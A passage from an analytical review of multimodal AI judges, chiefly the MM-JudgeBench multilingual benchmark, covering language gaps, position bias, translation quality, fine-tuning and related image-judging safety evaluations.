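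Lee and colleagues tried two prompts for missing or mismatched evidence. The first told the judge to check the question, the image and the answer, and the second also told it to inspect them one at a time before reaching a conclusion. The second prompt raised the average across the nine types from 0.66 to 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 0.61 to 0.65 for GPT-5 mini. LLaVA-Critic-7B's average hardly changed with the second prompt and fell from 0.65 to 0.60 with the first, perhaps because critic training had tied the model to a particular style of instruction.

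Cai and colleagues tested whether five prompts could make ten judges less ready to accept answers that come with explanations. Telling the judge to decide conservatively worked best, increasing the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to explanations alone. A judge that rejects 30 of 100 wrong answers with explanations would then reject 37 or 38, still fewer than the average of 42 without explanations. Having the judge answer the question first increased rejection by 13%. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0, so developers would need to test it on their own judge.

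In the procedures that start with observations or with the judge's own answer, any candidate answers already in the prompt can influence what the judge reports seeing, as the figure for Russia apparently did. A stricter version would have the judge describe the image or answer the question in a separate step, before it receives any candidate answer. This would require an extra call to the model, and the judge might leave out the one detail on which the answers differ. It could look at the image again for that detail, but by then it would have read the answers.

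## Judging images in languages other than English

A photograph shows a dog on an orange leash tied to a bench, and the question asks for the main objects. One answer lists the dog, the leash and the bench. The other adds a table and a nonexistent inscription on the bench, "WATSON BOWL". Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small proprietary model from Google, judged the two answers in English and chose the first, because the second contained an invented inscription. When it judged French translations of the same text, it chose the second answer and praised it for identifying the inscription correctly.

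*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce MM-JudgeBench, a benchmark that tests image judges in 25 languages. The example shows that a judge's verdict on an image can change with the language of the text. Over all the pairs from the same source, this judge scores 41.7% in French and 40.2% in English, so the example doesn't show that it is worse in French. The paper doesn't report how often a judge's verdicts in other languages contradict its English ones.

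### How the benchmark was built

MM-JudgeBench has more than 60,000 pairs. About 31,000 are VL-RewardBench pairs in 25 languages, and the other 30,000 come from OpenCQA, a set of open-ended questions about charts. Gemini-3-Pro translated the questions and answers from English into 24 languages: those of M-RewardBench plus Bengali and Kazakh. Laskar and colleagues class only Kazakh as low-resource. The images are unchanged, including any English text in them.

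Laskar and colleagues tested 22 judges, 7 proprietary and 15 open. They gave each judge an image, a question and two answers, and required it to pick the better answer and give a brief reason. They presented every pair in both orders, and each judge's score is its average accuracy across the two orders.

PolyVis, a smaller benchmark, preceded the one that Laskar and colleagues call the first large-scale benchmark to combine languages and images. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge under Multilingual, Multimodal and Multi-domain Constraints* introduced PolyVis, which tests judges in 12 languages on hallucinations, safety, knowledge and reasoning. The paper found that a judge's performance depends on the combination of language, task and model.

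### English against the other languages

Laskar and colleagues also translated Multimodal RewardBench, mainly to use as training data, and tested some of the judges on it. The table gives accuracy in percent on both translated benchmarks. The averages for the other 24 languages are calculated from the published scores, and a dash means there is no published score.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench: English | Other 24 | Kazakh | Multimodal RewardBench: English | Other 24 | Kazakh |
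|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5-Nano | 71.2 | 73.3 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 54.6 | 56.5 | 51.9 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 | 63.2 | 60.8 | 52.1 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 64.3 | 57.9 | 49.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 40.1 | 63.3 | 61.8 | 59.3 |
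| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 50.1 | 49.5 | 52.5 | – | – | – |

GPT-5 scores between 80.6% and 82.5% in every language on VL-RewardBench, with an average of 81.3%. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open judge, averages 68.8%. It is almost as accurate in the other languages as in English, except in Kazakh, where it scores 7.6 points lower. The gap between the two judges therefore widens from 12 points in English to almost 19 in Kazakh.

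In Laskar and colleagues' table, English is the highest-scoring language for only 5 of the 22 judges on this part, although they say most judges do best in English. Greek is the only language in which GPT-5-Nano scores lower than it does in English, and Kazakh is the only one for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The way VL-RewardBench was made may explain some of this. It used four small models to select its general and hallucination pairs. If the English wording contributed to those models' errors, translation may have made the pairs easier. On Multimodal RewardBench, which has no such filter, GPT-5-Nano does best in English. This is only one judge, but it suggests that VL-RewardBench understates how much worse judges do outside English.

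A model that scores near chance in English has little room to drop in other languages, which can hide a language gap. InternVL-3.5-8B looks steady across languages on VL-RewardBench, where it scores barely above 50% even in English. On Multimodal RewardBench, it scores 64.3% in English but 14.8 points lower in Kazakh and 14.6 points lower in Greek.

### Why some scores are below 50%

Laskar and colleagues counted a response as wrong if their script couldn't extract a verdict from it. This matters most for LLaVA-Critic-7B, which followed the required output format in only 69.3% of its responses. A judge that gave unusable responses to 31 of 100 pairs and guessed at random on the rest would score about 35%, so LLaVA-Critic's 49.5% is better than guessing.

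It is uncertain how much better the critic is. If every badly formatted response counted as wrong, the critic was right in about 71% of the remaining cases. But the script may have recovered verdicts from some of those responses, which would make the true figure lower. Li, Wei and colleagues tested LLaVA-Critic on the English original with a different prompt and report a gain of 14.7 points over LLaVA-OneVision-7B. That implies an accuracy of 44% to 51%, depending on which average the gain refers to. Language isn't the cause of the low score, since the critic reaches only 50.1% in English and does best in Kazakh.

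Formatting errors don't explain the other low scores. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averages 40.8% despite using the required format 98% of the time, and Gemma-3-12B averages 42.0% despite using it 99.84% of the time. Both probably make many of the same mistakes as the four small models used to select the pairs. They don't generally prefer the worse answer, since they score 60.5% and 57.6% on the translated Multimodal RewardBench.

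The type of question makes a larger difference than the language for the strongest judges. GPT-5 averages 83.6% on hallucination pairs and 87.7% on reasoning pairs, but 60.9% on general questions. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures are 73.4%, 68.5% and 49.7%. (The paper's text gives these last three as averages over all models, but its table lists them for Qwen3-VL-32B.)

### Charts with labels from GPT-5

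OpenCQA has no preference labels, so Laskar and colleagues used GPT-5 to choose between answers by two older models, Gemini-1-Pro and Claude-3-Haiku. The chart scores therefore measure agreement with GPT-5. At least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5% of the 300 samples checked. That makes the labels good enough to compare weak judges with strong ones, but an open judge whose preferences are similar to GPT-5's will still score higher than one whose preferences differ.

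Qwen3-VL-32B again leads the open judges, with an average of 67.4%. Laskar and colleagues conclude that judging charts is less sensitive to language, because scores vary less across the 25 languages than they do on VL-RewardBench. But for the three judges in this table, the gap between English and the other languages is larger on charts than on VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench: English lead over the other 24 | Charts: English lead over the other 24 |
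|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4 | 7.4 |

Variance across 25 languages rises only slightly when one language scores higher than the rest. If 24 languages score 67 and English scores 71, the variance is about 0.6. On the charts, English is the best language, or ties for best, for 13 of the 15 open judges.

One possible reason is that the text in the charts is English. In Laskar and colleagues' example, the chart reports American opinions on private space companies. A judge given a French question about space debris has to match French words in the answers to English labels in the chart, while a judge given the question and answers in English can look for the same words. Translating the chart labels would test this explanation.

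### Position bias outside English

Laskar and colleagues measure position bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy when the same pairs are shown in the opposite order. On the VL-RewardBench pairs, the difference averages 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 55.9 for InternVL-3.5-2B. InternVL-3.5-2B averages 53.6% accuracy, so it is right on roughly 82% of pairs in one order and 26% in the other. Among the better proprietary judges, GPT-5-Mini has the smallest bias, while Grok-4.1-Fast has a very large one despite an accuracy of 71.3%.

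All three open model families rely more on position outside English.

| Model family | Position bias in English | Position bias in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 15.8 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

Outside English, the five InternVL judges lose only about 3 points of accuracy on average, but their position bias almost doubles. A developer who shows a judge each pair only once would rely on verdicts that are much less stable in Hindi than in English.

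Position bias looks far smaller on charts, between 0.9 and 6.2 points for every open judge, but this may be an artifact of the measure. If GPT-5 preferred the first answer in half of the chart pairs, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 50% in both orders and appear unbiased. The measure detects position bias reliably only if the better answer is usually in the same place. Counting the pairs where a judge's verdict changes with the order would avoid this problem.

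### Asking for reasons

Laskar and colleagues also ran two judge models without asking for reasons. Accuracy fell by 2.2% for Qwen3-VL-2B and 4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers take as support for having judges include reasons in their output.

However, as with LLaVA-Critic, the required output puts the winner before the reason, so the reason can't influence the verdict. Asking for a reason might still help, for instance by making the judge evaluate more carefully, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning before the verdict helps. Putting the reason first would test that.

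### Training on translated pairs

The translated Multimodal RewardBench contains more than 100,000 pairs, made from fewer than 5,000 English ones. Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on these pairs for two passes, training it to give only a verdict. The fine-tuned model reached about 72% accuracy on the translated VL-RewardBench. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 14 points lower when prompted for only a verdict and 10 points lower when prompted for a verdict and a reason. The fine-tuned model also beat the larger Qwen3-VL-32B without fine-tuning.

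The two datasets may share some questions. Laskar and colleagues describe them as disjoint, but Yasunaga and colleagues took 630 of their English pairs from MMMU-Pro, which also supplied reasoning pairs for VL-RewardBench. A model could learn the answer to a test question during training, even if the pairs differ.

Shared questions can't explain the whole gain. Ten points equal 125 of the 1,250 pairs in each language. The untrained model got about 113 of the 318 reasoning pairs wrong, so correcting all of them would add only 9 points. At least some of the gain must come from the hallucination and general pairs.

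It is less clear that the translations helped. Laskar and colleagues don't compare this model with one trained only on the English pairs, and they report a single average gain instead of one for each language. For text, English data alone transferred well to Spanish and Chinese. The same might be true here, with most of the gain coming from training on judging images, whatever the language.

### How much depends on the translator

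Laskar and colleagues repeated the test of the Qwen3-VL judges with translations by two weaker models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-32B. LaBSE automatically measures how close a translation is in meaning to the original. The English pairs need no translation, so the last column assumes that the English score stays at 69.6%.

| Translator | LaBSE score | Average accuracy | English lead over the other 24 |
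|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 68.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.88 | 64.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 58.1 | 12.0 |

The ranking of the judges stayed the same with all three translators. Laskar and colleagues conclude that the differences between languages come from how the judges behave, not from the translation.

The preserved ranking is evidence for the order of the models, at least within the Qwen3-VL family, but not for the size of the gaps between languages. If a poor translation lowered every judge's Kazakh score by 5 points, the ranking wouldn't change, but the gap between English and Kazakh would be 5 points too large. With the same judge and images, the English lead in the table ranges from less than 1 point to 12, depending only on the translator.

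A poor translation can also make a label wrong. If a translator left the invented inscription out of the second answer about the dog, the benchmark would still label that answer as worse, even though it no longer contained the error.

Laskar and colleagues checked the Gemini-3-Pro translations mostly by translating them back into English. An annotator rated about 200 of the results and found major errors in 0.5%. This method can miss problems, because a clumsy or overly literal Kazakh phrase may translate back into perfect English. A native speaker also rated 300 Bengali samples and found no major errors. No native speaker checked the translations into Kazakh, the language in which many judges did worst.

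In the paper's example of the translator's output, the German version of the dog question has a copy of the first answer where the question should be. This could be a slip in preparing the paper, and the automatic filter should catch such an error in the data. If the error reached the benchmark, the judge would have to compare two answers without knowing the question.

Bad translation probably isn't the main reason for the drop in Kazakh. GPT-5 scores 80.6% on the Kazakh pairs, only 1.1 points below its English score, so the translations must keep most of the information a judge needs. Qwen3-VL-32B loses 7.6 points on the same text. It may understand Kazakh less well than GPT-5, or it may cope less well with imperfect Kazakh. Native-quality translations would be needed to tell which.

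### Without the image, and with native material

Laskar and colleagues didn't run the judges without images, so their results can't show whether judges rely more on the text in some languages than in others. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite may have misread the bench when it judged in French, or it may simply have accepted what the longer answer said.

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues translated 320 prompts that are dangerous only with an image, such as "Should I jump in front of this?" with a picture of a train. Japanese speakers corrected the translations, and others rated 400 responses from five models. GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash then judged the responses with and without the image. The table gives each judge's macro F1, which averages its performance on safe and unsafe responses and has a maximum of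 1.

| Judge | With image | Without image | With image and reference answer | With reference answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The image helps slightly in three of the four comparisons. Responses often name the danger in the picture, so a judge can often infer what the image shows without seeing it. The differences also rest on few cases, since only about 40 of the 400 responses were unsafe. Gemini-3-Flash's detection rate rises from 28% without the image to 32% with it, a difference of about two responses.

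Both judges missed about two thirds of the unsafe responses even with the image. A human-written reference answer raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 34% to 70%, but it also made GPT-4o mark down safe responses just for being short, such as a plain "no". Noe and colleagues didn't run the judges on English versions, so the results don't show whether the judges use images less in Japanese than in English. The judges rated single responses for safety rather than choosing between two answers.

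MM-JudgeBench also has a gap in its coverage of text inside images, since all of its images come from English benchmarks. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) tested a judge on images in which a model had edited text in one of 12 languages. Native speakers scored 240 of the edits. Their agreement with the judge, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, ranged from 0.67 to 0.78 by language. These figures are encouraging, but each language has only 20 edits and one human rater. The judge also received a reference image, so it could compare the edited text with a correct version without reading the language well.

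*VISTA-Bench* (2026) covers image translation and compares two judges, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, with human annotators on 440 images. Both judges ranked four translation models in the same order as the annotators and scored them slightly higher, by about 1.8 points on average. Because the rankings compare only four average scores, they don't establish that the judges are right about individual images.

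Questions and photographs from outside the English-speaking world remain the least tested. Noe and colleagues collected 82 images from Japan, including one of a 10,000-yen note, but used them to test models that answer questions, not judges. On 37 matched prompts, the share of useful answers from Qwen3-VL fell from 54% with the original images to 32% with the Japanese ones, although it recognised the images about as well. Judges built on the same models might also do worse on local images. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), five multimodal judges and representatives of five African communities rate the same illustrated stories for cultural fit, using the same criteria. A comparable test for reward models would need preference pairs about local images, with questions and preference labels from native speakers.
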